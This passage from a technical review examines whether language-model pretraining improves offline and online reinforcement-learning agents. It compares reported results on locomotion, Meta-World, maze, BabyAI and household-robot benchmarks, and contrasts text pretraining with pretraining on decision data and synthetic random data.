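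This seems to conflict with the VirtualHome result, where the form of the input hardly mattered, but the two are consistent if performance depends on goals and observations sharing a code. With a text grid, "ball" has the same vector in the instruction and in the cell that contains the ball. The index numbers in VirtualHome also matched between goals and observations. The convolutional layers removed this match, so the network had to learn which visual pattern goes with which word. A network with random starting weights might also learn faster from a shared code, so part of the benefit in BabyAI may not need pretraining. Li and colleagues did not test the shared-code explanation.

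### Unseen tasks shown in a short recording

Yang and Xu tested tasks in which the reward changes and no text identifies it. They compared their policy with Prompt-DT, a baseline that has no language model. Both policies have to identify the task from five recorded steps, and neither policy's weights change at test time.

Four of the five benchmarks test the agent on tasks it did not see in training. Each has five held-out tasks: target speeds for HalfCheetah, directions for Ant, and positions for a robot arm to reach or to carry an object to in Meta-World. The fifth, HalfCheetah direction, has only two tasks, running forward and running backward, and the agent trains on both. This is also the benchmark on which the language model did better than Prompt-DT in every version and with every amount of data. Yang and Xu trained each method on the full dataset and on a tenth of it, with three seeds.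 The returns below are for their policy without the extra loss that separates tasks, the version closest to a plain language model.

| Return on test tasks | Prompt-DT, full data | Language model, full data | Prompt-DT, 10% | Language model, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah direction (not new) | 933.9 | 944.3 | 890.4 | 927.8 |
| HalfCheetah speed | −34.7 | −36.2 | −42.5 | −37.3 |
| Ant direction | 396.1 | 361.0 | 361.1 | 353.6 |
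| Meta-World reach | 692.3 | 431.9 | 601.6 | 446.0 |
| Meta-World pick and place | 3,773.8 | 3,700.3 | 3,062.7 | 3,555.5 |

With the full data, the language model did worse on all four benchmarks with unseen tasks, although on two the difference is well within the variation between runs. With a tenth of the data, it did better on two and worse on two. Only the Meta-World differences are clearly larger than this variation, and they are in opposite directions. Yang and Xu conclude that language initialisation beats Prompt-DT when data are limited, but the result on the reaching task contradicts this.

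The same results look more favourable to the language model when we compare how much each model lost after the data was cut by nine tenths. On pick and place, Prompt-DT lost 711 points and the language model lost only 145. The language model also lost less, or nothing, on the other unseen tasks. Pretraining could explain this by making up for missing data, but so could the use of frozen blocks with LoRA, which limited overfitting in Shi and colleagues' experiments even when the blocks had random weights. Yang and Xu did not test their network with random weights, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

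Adding a loss that makes the recordings easier to tell apart raised the return in some cases. One form of the loss improved the full-data result on HalfCheetah speeds to −31.6, and another improved the result on Ant directions to 412.5. The comparison with Prompt-DT on Ant is uncertain, because Yang and Xu report a mean of 396 for Prompt-DT, but the five scores they list average 429. If 429 is right, Prompt-DT beat every version of their method there. Yang and Xu also tried the loss on ordinary text that Shi and colleagues had used, and it made little difference on most of the benchmarks.

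The system in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* did better in a similar test. It scored 52.3% on unseen Meta-World tasks after a few demonstrations, compared with 43.5% for Prompt-DT. The gain could come from its extra generated trajectories rather than from better starting weights.

### Unseen tasks described in words

*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* provides the most useful evidence on what a language model contributes. Its system, CoTA-DT, receives a one-line description of a new task, such as "rotate faucet clockwise", but no demonstration. It turns the description into a list of 64 numbers, the task vector, which is added to the policy's input in front of the states and actions. After 20 steps in the new task, a small separate network starts to recompute the task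 vector from what the agent has just done and the rewards it has received.

During training, CoTA-DT learns task vectors from recorded behaviour and moves each one closer to the encoded description of the same task. This alignment lets it produce a usable task vector from a new description. The policy also learns to predict the next state, the next reward and the return-to-go. One language model, a frozen Llama-3.2 with LoRA, both encodes the descriptions and chooses the actions.

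CoTA-DT was trained on 18 Meta-World tasks, with 200 recorded runs each from policies of mixed skill, and tested on four others. The same paper also reports tests on new directions for Ant, new speeds for HalfCheetah and new target positions for a point moving in a plane. The strongest earlier method, T2DA-T, also gives a Decision Transformer a description of the task, encoded with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

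| Return on unseen tasks, no demonstrations | Meta-World | Ant direction | HalfCheetah speed | Point position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTA-DT with pretrained Llama | 1,292.5 | 981.3 | −76.5 | −7.9 |
| Small policy from scratch, with CLIP for the text | 1,218.2 | 957.3 | −84.6 | −8.4 |
| T2DA-T | 1,103.5 | 955.0 | −90.7 | −8.7 |
| CoTA-DT with random frozen weights | 916.8 | Not tested | Not tested | −11.2 |
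| CoTA-DT without alignment to descriptions | 868.0 | 794.2 | −110.8 | −12.3 |

The small policy starts from random weights, so its ability to choose actions does not come from text, yet on Meta-World it came within 74 points of the full system. Knowing which task to do mattered far more, since removing the alignment between descriptions and behaviour lowered the return on Meta-World by 424 points. Across the four benchmarks, removing the alignment reduced performance four to nine times as much as replacing the language model with the small policy.

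Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from identifying the task from its description, and much less from using a language model to choose the actions. The language model's remaining gain of 74 points on Meta-World is real but modest. It is about three and a half standard errors, and it combines the effects of pretraining, a much larger network and a different text encoder. On the other three benchmarks, the small policy kept a smaller share of the improvement over T2DA-T, from 9% on Ant to 43% on HalfCheetah, but the total improvement was also small.

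The result with random frozen weights fits the same explanation. That network also had to encode the descriptions, and its returns are close to those of CoTA-DT without alignment on both benchmarks where it was tried. It probably failed mainly because it did not encode the descriptions well enough to distinguish the tasks. Testing a random network that chose actions while CLIP encoded the text would settle the question, but the paper does not do this.

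Replacing Llama with the much smaller GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, supports the same conclusion. With GPT-2 as both text encoder and policy, the return on Meta-World was 1,186.7, slightly below the 1,218.2 from a small policy that had no language pretraining and used CLIP as its text encoder.

In further tests of CoTA-DT on the new Meta-World task, a one-line description helped about as much as three recorded demonstrations. The model scored 1,295.8 with three demonstrations and no description, almost exactly what it scored with a description and no demonstrations. Adding the description to five demonstrations raised the score from 1,318.0 to 1,384.7, with no change to the policy's weights.

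The network may have relied more on the wording of the task descriptions than on their meaning, because it learned from 45 descriptions written to a single template. In the task with the moving point, adding the irrelevant phrase "the weather is nice today" to the description lowered the return from −7.9 to −11.5, nearly as low as without alignment. The paper calls performance across different wordings "remarkably stable", but this drop is more than four times CoTA-DT's lead over T2DA-T. When the target is just a position, an angle or a speed, giving the network the number directly might work as well as any sentence.

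The Meta-World figures also come from only four unseen tasks. The standard errors reflect variation between five training runs, and a different set of tasks could change the results by more than that variation. Each method is scored at its best checkpoint, which tends to overstate the performance of unstable policies.

### Pretraining on other decision tasks

A network can also pretrain on recorded behaviour from many other tasks, which resembles a new task much more closely than text such as Wikipedia does. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million weights on 709.7 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, simulated driving and the heating of buildings. They kept back 46 tasks for testing.

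Each training example pairs a situation with a shuffled set of steps from the same task, including their actions and rewards. The network learns to predict what an expert would do in that situation. It does this across 209 tasks, so it has to identify the task from the steps. At test time its weights stay fixed, and it either receives up to 2,500 steps of expert behaviour or starts with no steps and collects its own as it acts.

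Given expert demonstrations from the unseen tasks, Vintix II slightly exceeded the expert in the driving domain, with a normalised score of 102, and matched it in a set of control problems, with a score of 100. It scored 92 and 78 in two building energy management domains. On five unseen Meta-World tasks, its return was 8.2% higher than that of REGENT, an agent that looks up similar situations in stored demonstrations, when both had the same number of demonstrations. When it started without demonstrations, Vintix II did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but worse on Meta-World and on tasks with two robotic hands.

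Many of the unseen tasks are variations on the training tasks. In the locomotion domain, for example, the test changes the physical parameters of known robots. The experiments with language models do not test new dynamics of this kind. Every unseen task also belongs to one of the ten training domains. The network has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same kinds of input and output, so it needs new layers for an entirely new domain. Language models have the same limitation on wordless tasks.

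The main drawback of decision pretraining is the amount of data it needs. CoTA-DT's Meta-World dataset has at most 720,000 steps. Vintix II used 67 million from Meta-World alone, more than 90 times as many, and over ten times that in total. If all of that counts, as it does under strong transfer, decision pretraining doesn't reduce the total data needed for a single new task, only the total for many new tasks that share it. The same is true of pretraining on text, but the text already exists. Polubarov and colleagues point out that their dataset still has less than one token per weight, whereas research on language models recommends about 20.

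These experiments don't directly compare pretraining on language with pretraining on decision data. Polubarov and colleagues compare their system only with REGENT and their own earlier agent, both of which also learned from decision data, and CoTA-DT's baselines include no agent pretrained on a comparably broad collection of tasks. The two systems' Meta-World results can't be compared fairly either, because the training tasks, the amount of data and the scoring all differ. A fair test would use three versions of the same transformer, one pretrained on text, one pretrained on trajectories from other tasks and one with random weights, and give them the same small dataset and the same unseen tasks.

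## Does it help on long routes and instructions with many steps?

So far, pretraining on text has clearly helped agents with household tasks expressed in words, but it is doubtful whether it helps in mazes that involve no text. A Hopper run can last 1,000 steps, but the policy can choose each action almost entirely from the robot's current posture. Finding a way through a maze or putting three objects away in different places is harder because what the agent did many steps ago affects what it should do now. Pretraining on text might help with this because predicting a passage also depends on things mentioned much earlier.

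### Joining parts of different runs

Recorded data rarely contain a good long route in full, so an offline agent often has to combine parts of different runs. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the dataset has three runs. Two start at A. One goes right to a junction B and then into a dead end, and the other goes left into a different dead end. The third run starts elsewhere, passes through B and reaches the goal.

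A value-based method can find the route from A. The third run gives the move from B toward the goal a value of 1, and the update carries that value back:

$$Q(A, \text{right}) \leftarrow 0 + \gamma \max_{a} Q(B, a) = \gamma, \qquad Q(A, \text{left}) \leftarrow 0$$

The update uses the best action at B from any run, so it doesn't matter that the run from A to B ended badly. But the Decision Transformer's labels depend on how each run ended. Both runs from A earned nothing, so going right and going left are both labeled with a return-to-go of 0. When the user asks for a return of 1 at A, the labels don't favor going right.

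*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) proves this with an example that has three states, two actions and two steps. Both first actions appear in the data equally often with a return-to-go of 1, although the best possible return is 2. A policy conditioned on a return of 2 therefore has no basis for choosing between them. The proof assumes that a network given an unseen target acts as it would for the targets in its data, and real networks may generalise better.

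Learning from returns has other problems besides stitching. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is guaranteed to find the best policy only if outcomes are nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action. When luck matters, a high return may come from a bad gamble that paid off, and the network learns to repeat the gamble. Incomplete recordings are also a problem, because the return-to-go omits the rewards after a break. *ACT* (2023) reports that cutting trajectories into chunks severely reduces the Decision Transformer's performance.

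Pretraining on text changes the network's starting weights but not these labels. A pretrained network might generalise better to a combination of place and target missing from its data, but learning to predict text doesn't make that especially likely. Adding data is a more direct remedy. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues for generating extra trajectories because initialisation alone cannot make up for scarce data.

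### Wordless mazes

Zhao and colleagues ran the most informative maze test. They used PointMaze, in which the agent steers a ball from a random starting point to a goal. The agent receives the positions of the ball and the goal but no information about the walls, so it has to learn the layout from past movements. The score is the number of steps taken, so lower is better.

| Steps to the goal | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
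|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer from scratch | 56.3 | 158.7 | 195.3 |
| LaMo (pretrained GPT-2) | 59.0 | 188.0 | 257.3 |
| LaMo with a gate on its attention heads | 55.0 | 146.3 | 203.0 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 58.0 | 134.0 | 162.0 |
| Decision Convformer | 54.3 | 236.3 | 288.0 |

In the smallest maze, all five methods did about equally well. In the large maze, LaMo's routes were 32% longer than those of the network trained from scratch. The difference was 62 steps, and each method's spread was about 14 steps. The value-based method found the shortest routes in both larger mazes, which fits the stitching argument.

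The Decision Convformer helps to explain LaMo's poor result. It is a Decision Transformer without pretraining that replaces attention with convolutions, which combine neighbouring steps. It scored slightly higher than LaMo on the medium datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, but took the longest routes in the larger mazes. A strong focus on recent steps seems to help locomotion but hurt navigation, whether it comes from GPT-2's attention heads or from the architecture. Zhao and colleagues also lengthened the gated network's window from 10 past steps to 50, which shortened its routes in the large maze from 236 to 203 steps but barely changed its Hopper score.

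The comparison doesn't prove that the pretrained weights caused the harm, because the maze results don't include LaMo with random frozen blocks. The results also don't show how performance changes with the amount of data, so we can't use them to calculate how many times less data pretraining would require.

Lv and colleagues found the opposite in a D4RL maze, where pretrained Qwen models beat identical models that started from random weights. But they used only the U-shaped layout, the smallest of the three, where Zhao and colleagues found little difference between methods. Their result is therefore weak evidence about longer routes, even apart from the doubts about how well they trained the model that started from random weights.

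The way Lv and colleagues collected their data also had a large effect. They gathered ten million steps twice with the same policy, once with random noise added to its actions and once without. A Qwen model trained on the noisy data reached a peak return of 220, while one trained on the clean data reached 150. The small Decision Transformer earned 175.5 on the expanded dataset, so a pretrained model with narrow data did worse than a small network with better data. Noise probably helped by taking the ball to places the policy would otherwise have missed.

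AntMaze would be a harder test because the agent has to make a four-legged robot walk as well as find its way through the maze. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) describes its observation as 27 numbers for the robot's body plus the coordinates of the robot and the goal. Each action has eight numbers, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Neither of the two maze comparisons above includes AntMaze. The little evidence on navigation without words gives no good reason to expect pretraining on text to help with long routes.

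### Household instructions

Tasks given as verbal instructions look more promising. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated household robot on 150,000 instructions, such as "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge." The robot starts in an unfamiliar house and receives images from a camera on its head. At each step, the policy chooses one of 70 ready-made skills, such as going to the sink or picking up an apple, and a run lasts at most 32 steps. The skills handle all the movement, so the test can require many decisions but doesn't require the policy to learn motor control.

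The policy is LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights. The instruction enters through the model's own vocabulary table, and each camera image becomes one vector. The language model and the image encoder stay frozen. Training updates only a layer that adapts the image vectors to the language model and a small network that chooses the skill. The policy can attend to every image since the start of the run, whereas a Decision Transformer with a short window loses the early steps.

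The policy learns by trial and error, not from recordings. The agent earns 10 points for completing the whole task and 5 for reaching a subgoal, and it loses 0.1 for an invalid action and 0.01 at every step. Picking up the right apple counts as a subgoal, so the agent gets some guidance long before it completes the task.

Szot and colleagues compared this policy with a transformer trained from scratch and with an LSTM that receives the instruction through Flan-T5, another pretrained language model. On 1,000 new tasks in new houses, the pretrained policy succeeded 42% of the time, the LSTM 25% and the transformer from scratch 17%. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between kinds of novelty.

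| Success rate, % | Pretrained LLaMA | Transformer from scratch | LSTM with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instructions | 99 | 90 | 98 |
| Same instructions, new houses | 96 | 90 | 95 |
| Reworded instructions | 92 | 59 | 85 |
| New objects | 95 | 58 | 83 |
| Three objects, after at most two in training | 47 | 15 | 19 |
| "If the fridge is open…" | 39 | 1 | 10 |
| Object implied by a situation | 34 | 4 | 15 |
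| Irrelevant text in the instruction | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Object described by its appearance | 26 | 3 | 6 |
| Place described by its surroundings | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| "All" objects of one kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row with three objects is the closest to a test of longer instructions. Pretraining raised the success rate from 15% to 47%, but the agent still failed more than half the time, typically after moving two of the three objects. If each object were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, those rates would correspond to about 53% and 78% per object.

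The 39% success rate on conditional instructions is weak evidence that the pretrained policy understands "if". The fridge is open in half of these tasks, and Szot and colleagues report that the agent doesn't check it before moving objects. An agent that ignored the condition and always moved the same one of the two named objects could succeed up to half the time. The pretrained policy may have understood only which objects to consider.

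These agents collect their data by trial and error, so learning in fewer steps also means using less data. The pretrained policy converged after 50 to 100 million steps and the transformer trained from scratch after about 500 million, so the pretrained policy needed 5 to 10 times less data on the training tasks. Part of this saving may come from exploration. A policy that starts with sensible guesses visits more useful situations and so collects better data, an advantage that disappears when both networks learn from the same recordings.

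The control is also imperfect because the transformer trained from scratch had two billion weights, all of which were trained, while the pretrained model had seven billion and its blocks stayed frozen. Large transformers are hard to train by trial and error from random weights. In a separate test with networks of 40 million weights and no language model, Szot and colleagues found that a transformer needed more experience than an LSTM at every batch size and was less stable with small batches. A smaller or better-suited network might have narrowed the gap, though probably not on instructions such as "a screw is loose in the sofa, bring something to fix it", where the agent needs to know what a screwdriver is for.

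Language models can use some of that knowledge without any training on the tasks. The 2023 version of ChatGPT planned from the instruction and short text feedback, without camera images, and completed 24% of the three-object tasks, more than the trained LSTM. Prompting has limits, however. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tested how well language models navigate grids described in text. Five worked examples in the prompt helped some models, but Llama-3.3-70B navigated markedly worse with them than without. The models it tested, including GPT-5, are no longer the strongest available.

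Szot and colleagues also compared the two policies on 55 Atari games, which involve no language instructions, with 100 million steps of practice on each game. The pretrained policy scored higher than the transformer trained from scratch on 43 of them, and its average score was three to four times as high. This is a much better result than Shi and colleagues got when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on recorded Atari play. But there were only two runs per game, and the baseline was again a transformer that learned by trial and error from random weights, so its weakness may explain a good part of the difference.

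### BabyAI in words

A smaller experiment has a more closely matched control. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes BabyAI's grid in sentences such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward". It trains a version of Flan-T5 with 780 million weights, also by trial and error, to choose among six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up".

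Carta and colleagues kept the language model's output layer. They put the goal, the latest observations and the list of commands into a prompt p, and scored each command a by how probable its words were:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j} \log P(w_j \mid p, w_{<j}), \qquad \pi(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell(a')}}$$

Here the w_j are the tokens of the command. The policy then changes as training makes the words of good commands more probable.

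On a mixture of tasks, the pretrained agent reached 80% success after 250,000 steps. A comparison network had the same architecture and a new output layer for the six commands, but its weights were random except in the vocabulary table. It was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, so the data-saving factor at 80% is at least 6. An agent that received the grid as symbols instead of sentences reached nearly 40%. These rates come from runs completed during training, which include more of the easy tasks because those finish sooner.

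In another test, where the agent only had to go to a named object, Carta and colleagues kept the pretrained blocks but replaced the output layer. The agent then needed about 250,000 steps before it did better than networks without pretraining. Pretraining only the vocabulary table made little difference. Much of the early advantage therefore depends on the link between the model's features and the words for the actions. The usual way of converting a language model to a policy breaks that link by replacing the output layer, and a wordless task has no words for its actions. Szot and colleagues also used a new output layer, but they trained for tens of millions of steps, so a slow start of this length would hardly show.

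After training, the agent's success rate fell by only 13% when invented words such as "faze dax" replaced the names and colours of objects. It fell by 87%, to 12%, when synonyms replaced the agent's own commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". In French, the agent succeeded 2% of the time at going to an object, compared with 30% for random actions. Szot and colleagues' agent handled reworded instructions much better, but that test changed only the agent's inputs, while this one also changed its outputs.

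Pretraining let the agent learn short tasks with much less practice, but this benefit did not extend to instructions that combined them. The agent mastered the separate tasks of going to an object and picking one up, but not picking up one object and then going to another. On a new combination, picking up one object and then a second, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 7% for Flan-T5 before training and 5% for random actions.

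Carta and colleagues also tested how much learning by trial contributed. With 400,000 steps on the task of going to an object, the agent that learned by trial succeeded 82% of the time. The same model reached 69% when it imitated that agent's recorded runs and 73% when it imitated a bot that never fails. Szot and colleagues also found that learning by trial worked better than imitation for the same number of runs. The savings in these two experiments may therefore not hold for offline learning.

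### Learning from unlabelled recordings

Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, tested an offline method on BabyAI grids with nine rooms. Their dataset had 800,000 steps from a mixture of policies, without rewards or a record of each run's goal. They also had a list of 500 goals written in words.

Their method, TEDUO, has three stages. First, a language model with 70 billion weights simplifies the description of each state and labels whether a goal has been met in a sample of states. Small networks trained on these labels then label the rest of the data. Second, Q-learning finds the best recorded action for every goal and state, and stores it in a table. Third, the researchers fine-tune Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, to produce the resulting sequences of actions from a written goal and description of the grid.

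On the training goals, plain imitation after the first stage succeeded 7% of the time, the Q-learning table 16% and the fine-tuned Llama 65%. Another comparison shows that the 49-point gap between the table and Llama can't be credited to pretraining. For that comparison, Pouplin and colleagues trained the standard BabyAI network, which has no language pretraining, on the same output of the first two stages.

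| Goals | Grids | Fine-tuned Llama, % success | BabyAI network, % success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 65 | 69 |
| Training | New | 53 | 45 |
| New | Training | 55 | 15 |
| New | New | 45 | 16 |

The BabyAI network did slightly better than Llama on familiar goals and grids, so the jump from 16% to 65% comes mostly from replacing a table with a network that can generalise to states missing from the table. Pretraining could explain at most Llama's advantage on new goals, which is 29 points in new grids and 40 in familiar ones.

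Even that is an upper limit, because the two networks also differ in architecture and size, and the researchers didn't test a Llama with random weights. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase the test goals, which therefore included words the BabyAI network hadn't learned. Some of its failures may be due to its small vocabulary rather than an inability to pursue a new goal.

Q-learning can join partial runs in the second stage by combining steps from different recordings before Llama trains on them. In a separate test, though, Llama itself combined skills. After training on both picking up boxes in open rooms and opening doors, it fetched a box from behind a closed door 60% of the time. It never succeeded when trained on only one of those skills. This is encouraging for tasks with several stages, but the test had no control to show whether pretraining was responsible.

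In the main experiment, the instruction with the most stages was to put one object next to another. Llama never managed this, even for training goals, while the BabyAI network managed it 7% of the time in the training grids.

Pouplin and colleagues tested longer routes directly by training Llama on grids with up to nine rooms and then moving it to larger ones.

| Success rate, % | 16 rooms | 25 rooms | 49 rooms |
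|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned, training goals | 53 | 35 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned, new goals | 36 | 31 | 25 |

Fine-tuning added 40 points on the training goals with 16 rooms and nothing with 49. On new goals, it added 23 points with 16 rooms and 6 with 49. The BabyAI network can't be used on these larger grids because its layers fit only one grid size, so Llama's ability to read a larger map as text is an advantage. But what Llama learned about getting around nine rooms helped little with 49, even though the objects, commands and wording of the goals were familiar.

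## Is it knowledge from text, or would meaningless data do as well?

Even where pretraining on text improves a policy, what the text means may have nothing to do with it. The way to find out is to pretrain the same network on meaningless sequences and compare the scores. If S is the score from each starting point, the gain from text splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{scratch}} = (S_{\text{meaningless}} - S_{\text{scratch}}) + (S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{meaningless}})$$

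The first bracket after the equals sign is the gain from meaningless data, and the last bracket is the extra gain from text. If the last bracket is zero, the gain didn't depend on meaning.

Even if pretraining on text and pretraining on random symbols raised the score equally, they could do so for different reasons. In that case, a network pretrained on both should gain more than a network pretrained on either alone. The choice of control also matters, because shuffling the words of a text destroys its grammar and meaning but keeps the frequency of each word, whereas random symbols keep none of these.

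### Symbols from a random Markov chain

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test on wordless tasks in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They generated sequences with a Markov chain, a process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend only on the current symbol. Their standard chain has 100 symbols. For each symbol i, they drew 100 uniformly distributed random numbers v and converted them to probabilities with a softmax:

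$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{v_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{v_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is normally 1. A lower temperature makes the next symbol more predictable, and a higher one makes all symbols almost equally likely.

Suppose there are only three symbols, A, B and C, and the random numbers for A are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 1.22, 2.46 and 1.65, which add up to 5.33. Dividing each by that total gives the top row of the table. The other rows come from the random numbers 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 for B, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for C.

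| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| C | 25% | 34% | 41% |

Starting from A, this chain might produce A, B, A, C, C, B. The network trains on such sequences exactly as a language model trains on text, by predicting the next symbol:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

When B follows A, a network that has learned the table has a loss of −ln 0.46, or 0.78, while one that gives all three symbols equal probability has a loss of 1.10. Once the current symbol is known, earlier symbols don't improve the prediction.

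With 100 symbols there is even less to learn, because the sequences are close to pure noise. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the most likely next symbol is at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one, so all the probabilities fall between about 0.6% and 1.6%. Knowing the table lowers the average loss only from 4.61 to about 4.56, less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues also produced sequences with no pattern by drawing each symbol independently and with equal probability. The best possible prediction is then always 1% for each symbol.

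They pretrained a network of ChibiT's size on these sequences for 20,000 updates, a quarter as many as they used for Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on the same 12 locomotion datasets, again with 20 seeds.

### Random symbols did at least as well as Wikipedia

| Pretraining data | Average score at the end of training | Average best evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 82.0 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 | 82.8 |
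| Independent random symbols | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 | 84.7 |

At the end of training, agents pretrained on text score 1.4 points lower than those pretrained on independent symbols and 3.7 points lower than those pretrained on Markov chain data. Based on the published spread between runs, the standard error of each difference is about 0.6 points.

Independent symbols' lead over Wikipedia is unreliable because it varies so much between datasets. Independent symbols scored ten points higher on Hopper's medium-replay data but eight points lower on Ant's medium-expert data. Wikipedia was also slightly ahead by best evaluation, so the safest conclusion is a tie. The Markov chain's lead is more convincing, since it beat Wikipedia on 10 of the 12 datasets and was ahead by both measures.

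Pretraining on Wikipedia and pretraining on the Markov chain also produced their largest gains on the same four datasets (medium-expert for Hopper and Ant, and medium-replay for Hopper and Walker2d). On the four medium datasets, neither raised the average by more than half a point. This pattern suggests a common cause, although part of it is an artefact of measuring both gains against the same baseline, the Decision Transformer. If the baseline had unlucky runs on a dataset, both gains there would look too large.

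A difference in the amount of pretraining doesn't explain the result. When Wang and colleagues pretrained on the Markov chain data for 80,000 updates, the same number as for Wikipedia, the average was 73.8. After only 1,000 updates it was 70.5, already level with Wikipedia. At the speed they report for the longest run, 1,000 updates would take less than two minutes on two graphics processors.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain either. A Decision Transformer trained for 120,000 updates, the same total as the Markov-chain network, scored 69.1. The Markov-chain network also reached 90% of the Decision Transformer's final score sooner on every dataset, after an average of 9,600 fine-tuning updates instead of 14,100. The 9,600 excludes 20,000 pretraining updates, so pretraining can reduce the total number of updates only if the pretrained network is reused.

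### More structure did not help

Text has a large vocabulary and connections that span many sentences. Wang and colleagues varied one property of the synthetic data at a time. If either property were the source of the benefit, making the synthetic data more like text in that respect should raise the score.

| Property of the synthetic data | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier symbols that affect the next one | 1, 2, 5 | 73.6, 73.0, 71.8 |
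| Number of different symbols | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 71.9, 73.6, 74.0, 72.9, 72.4 |
| Temperature | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 71.7, 73.1, 73.6, 72.4, 71.9 |

Longer dependencies lowered the score slightly, and increasing the vocabulary from ten symbols to 100,000 didn't improve it beyond the noise. Two even simpler exercises, repeating the current symbol and replacing each symbol with a fixed partner, gave scores of 70.0 and 70.4. Every kind of synthetic data did at least as well as Wikipedia.

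The differences among these settings are harder to interpret. A chain with a temperature of 100 is practically the same as independent symbols, yet the two scored 71.9 and 71.3, so gaps of about half a point are not meaningful. The standard chain's lead of 2.3 points over independent symbols is four times its standard error. But that error may not include the variation from using a different chain or pretraining the network again, and the standard chain contains hardly any pattern to learn.

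The comparison is also limited by model size. ChibiT has far too few weights to absorb much of an encyclopedia, so the experiment shows only that a tiny language model has no advantage over a tiny model trained on noise. A much larger model might have learned something from text that noise can't provide.

### A similar gain without a transformer

Wang and colleagues then tried the idea on Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the value-based method that had beaten their Decision Transformers. Its networks have two hidden layers of 256 units, use no attention, and don't process sequences.

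For these networks, the researchers generated data from an invented decision process with 100 states and 100 actions. A random policy picks each action, and a random table of probabilities picks the next state. Each state and action is a fixed list of random numbers between −1 and 1, with as many entries as the robot's own states and actions have. The network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. If Δ(s, a) is the list of states that followed s and a in the data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average:

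$$x^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\Delta(s,a)|} \sum_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} s'$$

When the researchers drew states and actions independently, all these averages were close to a single point, so a network could do well by ignoring its input. Pretraining on this independent data still raised CQL's average score from 78.0 to 83.7, compared with 84.9 after pretraining on the invented decision process. The pretraining took about four minutes, while CQL itself took almost five hours.

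Two medium-expert datasets account for 70% of the larger gain. HalfCheetah rose from 35.9 to 63.1 and Hopper from 59.3 to 90.2, while the gain over the other ten datasets averages 2.5 points. CQL's scores on that Hopper dataset are very erratic. Another batch of runs without pretraining averaged 71.4, and training for another 100,000 updates gave 41.6. All the fine-tuning runs for a given setting started from the same pretrained network, so the spread between them doesn't include chance variation from pretraining.

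CQL was not pretrained on text in this experiment, so the results don't compare text with noise, but they weaken a common explanation of why text helps. Lv and colleagues, for example, credit their pretrained models' success in the maze to sequence modelling and pattern recognition learned from text. That may be true of their models, but CQL's networks gained several points without learning to model sequences. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes the later optimisation smoother.

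### Shuffled and shortened pretraining

Shi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about language. They trained two networks with GPT-2's architecture, one on Wikipedia articles for only 100,000 steps and the other on the same articles with the words in random order. They then replaced GPT-2 with each network in LaMo, their method that combines frozen blocks with LoRA.

The networks differed greatly in how well they produced English. Given the opening "Hello, my name is Tom", the briefly trained network continued with an encyclopedia-style passage about reviewers praising a performance, while the network trained on shuffled text produced a string of common words such as "the", "of" and "to". As policies, both were competitive with the Decision Transformer but performed worse than the full LaMo on some tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model with stronger language ability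 transfers better.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The shuffled network differs from GPT-2 in the amount and type of its training data as well as in word order. Comparing the two networks trained on Wikipedia is cleaner, but the researchers don't report that the one trained on intact text did better. They also show learning curves but no table of scores, so the size of any difference is hard to judge.

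With random frozen blocks and no pretraining, LaMo beat the Decision Transformer by ten points on the locomotion tasks. So a network inside LaMo that was pretrained on shuffled text and only matched the Decision Transformer may have gained nothing from that training.

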